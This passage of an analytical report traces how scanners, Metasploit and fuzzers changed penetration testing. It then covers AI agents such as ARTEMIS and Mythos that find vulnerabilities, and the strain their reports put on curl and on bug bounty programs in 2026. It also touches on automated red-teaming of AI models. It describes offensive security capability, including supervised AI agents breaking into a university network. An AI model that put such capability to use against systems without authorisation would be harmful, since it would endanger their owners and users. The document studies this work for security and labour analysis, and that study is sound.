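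The code allows two main exceptions. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and openly but could not find anyone qualified. In either case, it has to justify the omission in a report to the EU's AI Office.

A developer that only attacked its own model with its own automated attacker would not meet this requirement, because no outsider would have evaluated the model. But the code accepts several methods of evaluation, including benchmarks and adversarial testing, and sets no minimum hours for manual attacks. An outside firm could therefore do most of the searching with an automated tool such as Shade, as long as the firm was qualified and independent and the test suited the risk.

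Independence could be hard to judge in practice. Gray Swan, for example, isn't part of any developer, but it depends on developers' business for both its automated tests and its contests. Requiring more human attackers can't resolve this. A thousand crowdworkers hired and directed by the developer might not satisfy the code, even though a small firm with a few experts and a good automated attacker might.

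## How scanners, exploit tools and fuzzers changed security testing

Security testers were arguing about how much of their work machines could do long before anyone attacked a chatbot. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system or network, and between 1990 and 2020 a series of tools automated parts of it. That period is long enough to see what testers did next, what happened to their pay, how newcomers entered the field and whether forecasts made at the time came true.

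### Penetration testing by hand

The "tiger teams" of the 1970s attacked computers without scanners, exploit tools or fuzzers. Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing* credits a 1972 report by James P. Anderson with setting out their basic steps, which were to find a vulnerability, design an attack on it, and then look for ways to neutralise the attack. According to the National Bureau of Standards (1976), it was generally acknowledged that an experienced programmer with enough time and a detailed knowledge of the system could break the security of most operating systems.

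Clark Weissman turned security testing into a procedure, the flaw hypothesis method, and was still refining it twenty years later. *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (Weissman, 1995) describes the steps. A team first studies the system's design and writes down every flaw it suspects, one to a sheet. It ranks the sheets by how likely each flaw is and how much damage it could do. The team then tries to confirm the best candidates, mostly by reading code and reasoning about it, because live tests are slow and expensive. When it confirms a flaw, it asks whether the flaw belongs to a larger class. In one such test, which Linde described in 1975, a coding error in an IBM operating system came from shared code, so the same flaw appeared in several places. Finally, the team recommends repairs.

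Four people working for six months on a weakly protected system typically produced about 1,000 hypotheses, checked 400 and confirmed 50 to 100, so each person confirmed one flaw every one or two weeks. The rate varied enormously. Weissman also cites a study of another IBM system in which each tester confirmed about one flaw an hour. Testing usually stopped when the money ran out.

The work was exhausting, and a team's productivity fell after about six months. Weissman advised moving people to other work at that point and mixing beginners with veterans, because he considered testing an excellent way to learn how systems work.

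Researchers had hoped from the start to automate the search for flaws, because they expected flaws to fall into recognisable patterns that a program could look for. But there were too many kinds of processor, operating system and programming language, and each needed its own version of the program. Weissman judged that automated tools had not succeeded at finding flaws, the part of testing that took the most thought. He expected them to do better as the industry settled on a few operating systems such as Unix, and he pointed to the program COPS as an early sign.

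### Scanners and the alarm over SATAN

COPS was a free collection of about a dozen small programs that checked a Unix computer for weak passwords, important files that anyone could overwrite and other common mistakes. Farmer and Spafford (1990), in *The Cops Security Checker System*, report that it usually took less than an hour to install and a few minutes to run. Over half of the systems they tested or heard about had a problem that could give an intruder full control.

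These flaws were easy to find and usually easy to fix, and a checklist could catch them because the same ones appeared on system after system. Farmer and Spafford expected experienced administrators to have little interest in COPS because they already had their own tools. The two worried more about people who would run it, see no warnings and stop looking for flaws.

Farmer then took a job at the computer maker Sun, where he was allowed to attack thousands of machines. In an interview with ;login: (2014), he recalled writing down every way he could think of to break into a computer, and spending one winter holiday getting into the workstations of the chief executive and all but one of Sun's 50 vice-presidents. With Wietse Venema, he put this kind of knowledge into SATAN, which they released in April 1995. Unlike COPS, which had to run on the computer it was checking, SATAN could examine other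 people's computers across the internet. *What SATAN Is* (1995), Farmer and Venema's description of the tool, says that it reported problems without exploiting them and explained how to fix each one.

The press expected SATAN to cause a disaster. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page in the tool's documentation, collects comparisons to automatic rifles, rocket launchers and a gun in the hands of a 12-year-old. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him when he announced plans to release it, although he described his departure as a mutual agreement. The critics' best argument, given in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995), was that the program would give anyone knowledge that only dedicated administrators had. The flaws it looked for had all been published, but only those administrators knew where to find them.

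Within a week of SATAN's release, the developer of a rival scanner joked on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that everybody seemed to have survived (quoted in Potter, 1995). The joke doesn't measure how many break-ins there were, but SATAN was easy to detect because a scan left obvious traces in the target's records. Farmer and Spafford had heard of two cases in which vandals might have used COPS, an earlier tool, to find a way in, but said that both weaknesses would have been easy to find without it.

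Scanners soon became ordinary products. Renaud Deraison released Nessus, a free scanner, in 1998, and companies such as ISS sold commercial ones. By 2000, some testing firms were selling little more than scans. Fennelly's *Hacker's toolchest* opens with the example of a vendor that charged $150,000 for two days of testing and only ran the ISS scanner.

The three professional testers Fennelly interviewed complained that untrained auditors were handing over scanner output they often didn't understand. One of them, Brian Martin, said that clients who wanted only that should buy the scanner themselves, since scanners always lagged behind the latest attacks. Another, Mark Abene, said his company went in after large audit firms had finished and broke into the client's most sensitive systems. These testers were competing with the audit firms, so they had reason to be harsh. Still, their account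 suggests that scanners allowed people with little skill to sell tests, while more skilled testers could charge for finding what the scans missed.

### What scanners missed

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna measured what scanners missed. They built a website for sharing and buying pictures, put 16 vulnerabilities in it and ran eleven scanners against it. All eleven missed about half of the vulnerabilities, and the expensive scanners were not reliably better than the free or cheap ones.

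Many of the failures came before any attack, because the scanners never reached the pages they needed to test. They had trouble creating accounts, filling in forms and completing tasks that took several steps. Other failures occurred because recognizing the flaw required understanding the site's purpose. One flaw let a customer use the same discount coupon repeatedly. A person sees at once that the shop would lose money, but a scanner can't distinguish each request from a normal purchase.

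Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, compared a person with a tool more directly. Nine teams had each built the same web application for a programming contest. A reviewer read the source code of all nine applications, and an automated tool attacked them while they ran. Together they found 91 vulnerabilities. The reviewer alone found 52, the tool alone found 20, and both found the other 19.

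The reviewer did better overall but missed more than a fifth of the known flaws. The comparison was uneven because only the reviewer had access to the code, and it covered just one reviewer and one tool. But the results show which flaws each one found, and developers of AI models rarely disclose this about their own human and automated testing.

A person's experience also matters. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities, either as hackers or as employees testing their own company's software. Both groups described much the same process of gathering information, understanding the program, exploring it, recognising a vulnerability and reporting it. They differed in how well they knew the underlying systems and how many kinds of vulnerability they had seen, with hackers usually having seen more. The study relied on people's accounts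 of their own work and didn't compare them with automated tools, but it suggests why a staff tester with a good tool might still miss things that a hacker would notice.

### Pay and entry in the 1990s

Security testing became a recognised profession while scanners were spreading. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, uses archives and dozens of interviews to explain how hackers, whom governments and newspapers had treated as criminals, became employees. Hackers could show their skill by publishing vulnerabilities. On Bugtraq, which started in 1993, they discussed flaws with academics and system administrators, and some dropped their pseudonyms so that employers could see their work.

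Christian Valor, a hacker turned consultant, said in 1997 that he charged $2,800 a day to break into companies' systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Hacking Ain’t What It Used to Be’*. The same article describes young people downloading ready-made attack tools instead of devising their own, so tools had not yet driven down the price of a known expert. Buyers evidently found it hard to tell what they were paying for, since the two-day scan that cost $150,000 was about 27 times as expensive per day as Valor, though the vendor may have sent several people.

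American companies spent almost $6.3 billion on computer security in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*, and the research firm that supplied the figure expected the market to reach $13 billion by 2000. Scanners were only one influence on this market. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* also cites the dotcom boom, the Y2K bug and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Public embarrassment was another influence. After hackers had spent years demonstrating flaws in Windows, Microsoft made security its highest priority in 2002 and began hiring some of its critics.

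Ranum (2000) criticized the new profession, complaining that some former intruders had made millions of dollars from their old collections of attack tools while doing much the same things as before. On this view, a reputation for being dangerous was worth more than skill. The number of computers worth attacking was also growing quickly, so it is hard to attribute the growth in testers' work to automation.

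### Metasploit and ready-made exploits

A scanner reports possible flaws, and a penetration tester then has to show that an attacker could use them to get in. Testers do this with exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. In 2003, HD Moore worked on a small consulting firm's testing team, which relied on a large collection of exploits from public and underground sources. Many needed more work before the team could use them on a client's system, because they suited only one version of the software or came with no explanation of their limits. Moore's managers said there was no time to build anything better, so he did that work in his spare time.

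His program, Metasploit, put exploits into a common format so that a tester could pick one, choose what it should do after getting in and run it. Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that the first version had 11 exploits, and most people either ignored it or told him to drop it. The second version came out six months later with 19 exploits, all rewritten from scratch. Experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a toy for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they don't understand.

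People objected to Metasploit much as they had to SATAN. Moore told Infosecurity Magazine (*HD Moore, Chief Security Officer at Rapid7*) that people accused him of giving bad tools to bad people. He later told Rapid7 (2019), the security company that had by then owned Metasploit for ten years, that many people had thought the tool was unsafe and, in a lot of cases, that using it should be illegal.

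Metasploit automated the repetitive work of repairing and adapting known exploits. People still had to write the exploits, choose among them and work out how to get from one compromised computer to a more valuable one. Outside contributors wrote many of the exploits and learned by doing so. Moore reports that the core developers completely rewrote most newcomers' first two or three contributions but let them keep the credit. Later contributions needed less correction, until the developers could accept them as written.

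This is an exception to the worry that automation removes the practice beginners need. The tool took away some routine work, but beginners could still learn because its code was public and experienced people corrected their attempts. Those experienced people spent a lot of unpaid time on the project. When two of the core developers left in 2008 to concentrate on their jobs, Moore had to recruit replacements from the most motivated contributors. Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009 and hired full-time staff. According to Moore, they helped the project do more in three months than it would otherwise have done in a year.

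### Payment-card rules and a forecast of death

Regulation also helped testers. The card industry published version 1.0 of its security standard, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, in December 2004. The rules came to treat scans and penetration tests as separate requirements, so a company can't substitute a scan for a penetration test. The current version requires an external scan by an approved company at least every quarter and a penetration test every year, according to SecurityMetrics' *PCI Requirement 11*.

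In a statement about its new guidance, the payment card industry's standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council (2015), called penetration testing "a critical component" of the standard. The guidance covers the agreement with the client before a test, the attack itself and the report afterwards. But a rule that requires annual tests also creates customers who want only the certificate, and they have an incentive to choose the cheapest tester who will sign it.

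In late 2008, Brian Chess predicted that penetration testing would die in 2009. Chess was chief scientist of Fortify, which sold tools for finding flaws while programmers were still writing the software. He told IT World Canada that customers increasingly wanted to prevent security holes and not just find them. He did not expect testers to be suddenly unemployed, but said they "won't be as cool" and that penetration testing would come back as part of monitoring live systems.

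Other practitioners gave IT World Canada two main replies. Max Caceres of Matasano Security pointed out that programmers had long understood the most common flaws and kept making them anyway, so testers would always have something to find. Kevin Riggins, a security analyst, said that companies could not stop buying penetration tests while compliance rules required them. SensePost sold such tests, but its *Penetration Testing in 2009* (2008) granted that Chess was partly right. Chess soon took a milder position, writing in an article quoted in Carnal0wnage's *Thoughts On Pentesting Must Evolve Or Die* (2009) that testing would become "more like a product feature" than a separate product.

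Almost two years after the original forecast, Securosis' *Dead or Alive Pen Testing* found that penetration testing was changing but still alive. Chess was wrong about the date and about the trade as a whole, but closer to right about where automated testing was going, because developers were already making one kind of automated testing part of how they built software.

### Fuzzers and the work around them

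Weissman listed ten places to look for flaws and put coding errors last, because they had "no logic to them" and many were just typing mistakes. A theory about the system doesn't help a person guess where such a mistake is, but a fuzzer can trigger it without one by trying enough strange inputs.

The idea for fuzzing came during a thunderstorm, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line and noise on the line inserted random characters that crashed ordinary programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So deliberately fed random characters to nearly 90 programs on seven versions of Unix and crashed more than 24% of them. A computer generated the inputs, and the researchers read the code to find out why each program had crashed. They presented the method as a low-effort supplement to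 formal testing.

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. If a program rejects every file that doesn't start with one exact four-byte marker, a random guess gets past the check about once in 4.3 billion tries. Microsoft's SAGE avoided guessing by running the program on a valid file, recording the condition behind each decision and calculating a file that would reverse one of those decisions. It repeated this to explore new paths through the program. According to Godefroid, Levin and Molnar in *SAGE* (2012), the tool found about a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by fuzzing files during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other methods had missed these bugs.

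AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, was simpler. It made small changes to an input, kept any result that made the program run code no earlier input had reached, and then made further changes to the inputs it had kept. AFL was free and needed little setup, so many more people could use this kind of fuzzing. In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source software.

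By May 2017, producing inputs was no longer the bottleneck. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* update that month reports that the service was processing ten trillion inputs a day. In its first five months, the service found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities.

Much open-source software consists of libraries, collections of functions that other programs use and that do nothing when run alone. To fuzz one, somebody has to write a harness, a short piece of code that takes the fuzzer's input and passes it to the right function. For a mail program, the harness might send each input to the code that opens attachments. Whoever writes the harness decides what gets tested, since the fuzzer will never reach a function that no harness calls. A bad harness can misuse the library's functions and cause crashes that could never happen in real use.

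Google offered open-source projects $1,000 for connecting to OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for doing it especially well. These rewards paid for the setup that let a machine find vulnerabilities, whereas a bug bounty pays for reporting a vulnerability.

Triage grew too, because a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashes from a single mistake in the code. Google automated much of the sorting with ClusterFuzz, which groups similar crashes, shortens the input that causes each one and later checks whether a repair worked. Bugs now arrived faster, but developers, many of them volunteers, still had to understand each one, decide how much it mattered and write the repair.

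Writing harnesses had become the bottleneck in fuzzing, but within a few years this work was partly automated too. *FUDGE* (Babić and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from Google researchers that generates harnesses from existing programs. It produced thousands of candidates, and people still had to choose which to keep. Developers put more than 200 of them into continuous use, which led to over 150 repairs.

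### Mayhem at DEF CON

In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest to see whether machines could do the whole job without human help. Seven systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove the flaws were real by attacking their rivals, and repair their own copies of the programs. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize.

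Mayhem then entered the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where it played against 14 of the world's best human teams and finished last. The organisers had even adapted the contest to the simplified operating system built for DARPA's machines, so Mayhem didn't have to handle the full complexity of an ordinary computer. The result comes from a single weekend, and it compares a machine working alone with human experts who could use automated tools.

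In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili and colleagues applied a lesson from DARPA's contest, where their own machine had been a finalist. They let their system run the search and give people small, well-defined tasks when it needed help. If a program was a game, for instance, the fuzzer's random inputs might never get past the opening moves. A person could play it for a few minutes, and the system would use the recorded inputs as a starting point for reaching deeper code. With this help, the system found about 55% more bugs in the test programs than it did alone.

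Most of the helpers were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not security experts, and they helped by working out what a program was for. The machine did the specialised analysis, and helpers with no special training did the work it couldn't, although people often assume that experts will keep that work. If a whole occupation changed in this way, Autor and Thompson's theory would predict more jobs at lower pay. But the programs came from DARPA's contest and were much smaller than commercial software, so a large banking system might require more knowledge from its human helpers.

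### The waves compared

| Tools | What they took over | What people did next | Pay and entry | Forecast at the time, and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners, from 1990 | Checking for known flaws | Looked for what scans missed | Experts could charge high fees; people with little training could sell scans | A wave of break-ins; scanners became standard products |
| Metasploit, from 2003 | Adapting and running known exploits | Wrote new exploits and planned longer attacks | Beginners could learn by contributing to public code | A weapon for the unskilled; a security company bought and developed it |
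| Fuzzers, 1990 to 2020 | Producing inputs and detecting crashes | Wrote harnesses, sorted bugs and repaired them | Google paid projects up to $20,000 for setup | A cheap addition to other tests; largely correct |
| Mayhem and HaCRS, 2016 to 2017 | Finding and proving flaws in small programs, and in Mayhem's case repairing them | Supplied inputs that required understanding the program | Untrained workers could help | DARPA hoped for full automation; Mayhem finished last against people |

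The column on pay is the weakest, because it rests on a few quoted fees and rewards. None of its sources counts penetration testers before and after a tool arrived, so the history can't show whether scanners increased or reduced their number. People did repeatedly move to tasks closely related to those that tools had automated, at a time when the amount of software that needed testing was growing quickly.

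The forecasts also shared a mistake, which was to pay little attention to how slowly organisations fix known problems. That slowness kept both scanners and testers in demand. People who feared SATAN and Metasploit had concentrated on what the most malicious users would do with the tools, and Chess had concentrated on what customers said they wanted.

### Where the analogy with AI models holds and where it fails

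Some of these patterns have already recurred in AI red-teaming. A scanner's usefulness depended on how recently it had been updated, and Gray Swan likewise markets Shade as up to date. The eleven web scanners missed many of the same flaws, and the services that Zhou and colleagues tested on AI agents also tended to fail in the same places. A scenario for an AI agent also works much like a harness, because it determines what the automated attacker can reach.

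The most important difference between earlier tools and language models is that the earlier tools could not do the tasks that come before and after the search. SATAN could not identify new kinds of flaws to look for, and AFL could not select which function in a library was worth attacking. Testers had years to become good at these tasks while the tools improved at searching. Almost three decades passed between Miller's tests with random characters and Google's automatic generation of harnesses. Language models can already write most of the attack goals, as one did for Beutel and colleagues, so a red-teamer who moves from writing attacks to writing scenarios may find that a model can do that work too.

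Automated attackers also differ from the older tools in how they judge results. Fuzzers worked so well so early in large part because a crash is a clear signal that software can record without understanding it. Scanners failed where there was no such signal, as with the reused coupon. A language model can read an email assistant's reply and decide whether it misled the user, so automated attackers can now look for failures that used to require a human judge. Someone still has to check the model's verdicts, but that takes less work than making every judgment by hand.

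Fixing a flaw may leave more work to do in AI than in ordinary software. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually be confident that the same input won't cause the same crash again. Adversarial training only makes a failure less likely, and it can affect behaviour unrelated to the attack, so each new version of a model needs testing again. This gives automated attackers plenty of work, but it creates work for people only to the extent that the new failures are unfamiliar.

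Who owns the tools may matter just as much to independent testers. COPS, SATAN, Metasploit and AFL were all free, and working testers could study them, improve them and build businesses on them. Moore went from using a collection of other people's exploits to running Metasploit, which replaced it. Outside red-teamers can't do the same with GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it to itself.

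## AI agents in penetration testing and bug bounties since 2025

Outside testers can't use GPT-Red, but anyone can download ARTEMIS, an AI agent that looks for ways to break into ordinary computer networks. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan released its code along with the results of a trial against ten professional penetration testers, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

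Organisations that run bug bounties for ordinary software changed their prices and rules repeatedly in 2026, so this market gives an early view of what people do and earn once machines can search for flaws cheaply.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

The target was a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Jones (2025) identifies it as Stanford's in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Each professional received a student account and a flat fee of $2,000, and was asked to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. In ARTEMIS, one AI model supervised the work and assigned parts of it to up to eight others at a time. A triage module then checked whether each finding was relevant and reproducible.

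Lin and colleagues ran two versions of an AI agent for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the attacks. They scored each vulnerability on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit, whereas ordinary penetration tests put more weight on flaws that are easy to exploit.

| Participant | Findings reported | Share valid | Score | Cost of AI models per hour |
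|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | |

The version with several models came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The paper's summary includes both this result and a cost of $18 an hour, but the $18 version came seventh. The second-place version would cost $122,720 to run full-time for a year, close to the average American penetration tester's salary of $125,034. The $122,720 excludes supervision. A researcher watched every session and could stop it, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

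ARTEMIS had trouble with anything that required clicking through a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found that a remote-control web page let them take over Windows machines. ARTEMIS reported some minor configuration mistakes on the same page and moved on. It also reported some failed logins as successful because it misread the server's response, whereas a person looking at the screen would have seen the login page again.

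When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each one at least once. It could carry out the attacks but needed hints about where to look, and clients pay experienced testers for that kind of knowledge.

The professionals also missed some attacks. One noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately assigned a model to each promising target. The professionals had also given up on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it.

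Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which were each found by only one or two people. A company that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would therefore have gained from hiring several people. It might also have gained from running ARTEMIS several times, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that.

Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, so ten hours may have favoured whoever started fastest. The IT department also knew about the test and allowed actions it would normally have blocked. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the result, and Jones's account ends with an advertisement for Shade. But the models date from 2025, and an agent built on current ones would probably do better.

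### XBOW, DARPA's second contest and Mythos

Automated attackers were already collecting bounties by the time of the trial. SecurityWeek's *Will AI Kill the Bug Bounty Industry?* reports that XBOW, which builds them, had reached first place by June 2025 on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Software can work on many targets at once, so the ranking doesn't mean that XBOW would beat the best human hunter on any particular target.

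Lin and colleagues mention AI-based fuzzers that can patch vulnerabilities as well as find and exploit them. One of these, Atlantis, won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competition resembled the agency's 2016 contest, except that the flaws were in real open-source software.

The number of vulnerabilities reported as found with AI grew much larger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. According to SecurityWeek, the company said it had used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By May, Anthropic was reporting more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in open-source projects. At one hour each, checking them would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work.

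The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations, have published detailed accounts of such checks. In *ignore the slop*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg rejects calls to disregard reports written with AI, because those reports describe actual problems.

In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl for the project and sent a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. curl was a hard test for Mythos because it is unusually well checked and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

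In November, OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, sent a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the other four reports recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

About 91% of the scanner's reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The vulnerability rate better indicates the risk to users, while the overall rate better indicates the work for maintainers, who had 41 problems to fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

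### From junk reports to too many real ones

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne at the end of January 2026 because so many were worthless. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complaining of an "explosion in AI slop reports". Many took a lot of time to disprove, while anyone with an AI model could produce a plausible report in minutes and hope for a reward.

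The project also moved its reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls that move a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1 but did not bring back the rewards.

By April, the maintainers were no longer getting junk reports, but they had a new problem because reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Between 15% and 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and many others described real bugs. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. Developers from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend.

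Ending the rewards may have driven away the people who sent junk reports. AI models also improved over those months, so it's impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more. People kept sending curl good reports without pay.

By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. For each real vulnerability, he had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

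In July, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports, which Stenberg thinks may have been their best decision in a long while. But the reports resumed, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release planned for October 14 would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The maintainers brought the release forward because one of them was serious. By November, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May.

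Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The maintainers also now dismiss more claims about unlikely combinations of settings.

### Why HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty

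Press coverage often conflates the two problems. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), for instance, uses curl's decision in January to illustrate why HackerOne paused a different program on March 27. HackerOne was worried about good reports, not the bad ones that had led curl to stop paying.

The Internet Bug Bounty pooled money from software companies to reward people who found flaws in open-source software. InfoWorld, as quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, reported that the program had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. Its rules allowed a reward only after a project's maintainers had confirmed, fixed and disclosed the flaw. A report of an invented flaw therefore couldn't earn a reward, though it could still waste the maintainers' time.

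HackerOne (2026) explained that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws and changed the balance between findings and projects' capacity to repair them. The bounty program gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. That split made sense when finding a flaw was the difficult part, but after AI made finding flaws easier, most of the money still went to finders even though repairs needed it more.

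### New prices and barriers

Other programs mostly responded to low-quality reports. In February, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, closed its HackerOne page to new researchers without a record of good reports. They can still contact the security team through a chat group (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). In March, Mozilla announced rules for Firefox that favour novel research over findings that open-source tools or Mozilla's own processes already produce (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026).

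At the end of April, Google raised its top reward for an Android flaw from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to HotHardware, and cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their previous level, according to researchers cited by SecurityWeek. A complete chain of Chrome exploits can still earn up to $250,000.

According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy*, Google reasoned that AI makes it easy to write detailed Chrome reports of little value, while the best-paid Android flaws remain hard for AI to find. Google also began to give extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix. Although it was redistributing its rewards, it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

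In July, GitHub (2026) announced separate bug bounty rates for the public and for invited researchers it already trusts. The public rate is now $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Invited researchers get $1,000 and at least $30,000 for the same severities, along with faster responses. Researchers can qualify for the invited group with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers without a track record can initially submit at most four reports, which GitHub considers enough to show that they have found a real flaw.

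On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. The company blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and promises an update in early 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The company directs hunters to its other bounties or to a program that pays for security improvements.

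| Month in 2026 | Program | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | curl | Ended rewards | Invalid reports |
| February | Node.js | Closed its HackerOne page to unproven newcomers | Low-quality reports |
| March | Internet Bug Bounty | Paused | Discovery outpacing repair |
| April | Google Chrome and Android | Cut many Chrome rewards, raised top Android ones | Detailed reports of little value |
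| July | GitHub | Set higher rewards for an invited group | Growing queue of low-effort reports |
| October | Google open-source software | Stopped accepting product reports | Invalid automated reports |
| October | curl | Moved minor reports into public view | More real problems than maintainers could handle |

### What a filter can and can't fix

A simple formula shows why it matters which problem a program has. If *N* reports arrive, checking each one takes *t* hours, a share *v* of them need a repair and each repair takes *r* hours, then the total work in hours is

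$$H = N\,(t + v\,r)$$

Suppose 100 reports arrive. Each takes an hour to check, and each valid one takes ten hours to fix. If only five are valid, the maintainers spend 100 hours checking and 50 fixing. A filter that removes 80 of the invalid reports cuts the total from 150 hours to 70. If 60 are valid, the total is 700 hours, and even a perfect filter saves only 40 hours. Barriers for newcomers can therefore rescue a program like Google's, but they would do little for curl now.

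Both problems shift scarce human work from discovery to triage, and valid reports also require repairs. But the people who used to search for bugs don't necessarily get the new work. A bug hunter usually can't decide which of curl's bugs count as vulnerabilities or approve a change to its code. The maintainers do that, and HackerOne describes many open-source maintainers as overworked and underfunded volunteers. If AI red-teaming developed in the same way, contestants would lose work and the developers' own staff would have more.

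AI tools are also taking over some of the triage and repair. They now produce the demonstrations that prove a flaw is real, which used to be a difficult part of writing a report. HackerOne has added AI tools for checking submissions. Some of the patches in the OSS-Scanner reports were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the repair. Stenberg finds that AI reviewers catch problems in new code that people have missed, but he doesn't consider them good enough to replace human reviewers.

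Sprague (2026), who runs HackerOne, reports in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that the company's customers' backlog of unresolved critical bugs grew even though they cut the time they take to fix critical vulnerabilities by about 70% in a year. Sprague attributes the delay to the steps before the repair, such as confirming that a flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.

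### What hunters earn and what it costs to compete

Hunters earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Sprague treats this as evidence that AI isn't pushing people out, but the total doesn't show whether a typical hunter earned more. Sprague doesn't say how many hunters shared the money. If their number had grown by 50% while the total grew by 25%, average earnings per hunter would have fallen by a sixth. Sprague also acknowledges that the growth is uneven, with easy findings paying less.

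Bug bounty hunters are less positive. Cassim Khouani, who ranks among the top 30 on the platform YesWeHack, had Claude search for bugs overnight, and it found ten. Half were duplicates of other people's reports, and the rest waited weeks for triage, according to SecurityWeek. Khouani still calls AI "a multiplier, not a replacement" and thinks the hunters who succeed will be those who know where to look. That fits the ARTEMIS trial, in which the agent often needed a hint about where to look.

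Luke Stephens, another hunter, argues that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find bugs that once took years of experience. The supply of bugs has therefore grown faster than demand, and payments have fallen. According to tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, top hunters spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on AI models. Stephens worries the expense will shut out talented people who can't afford it.

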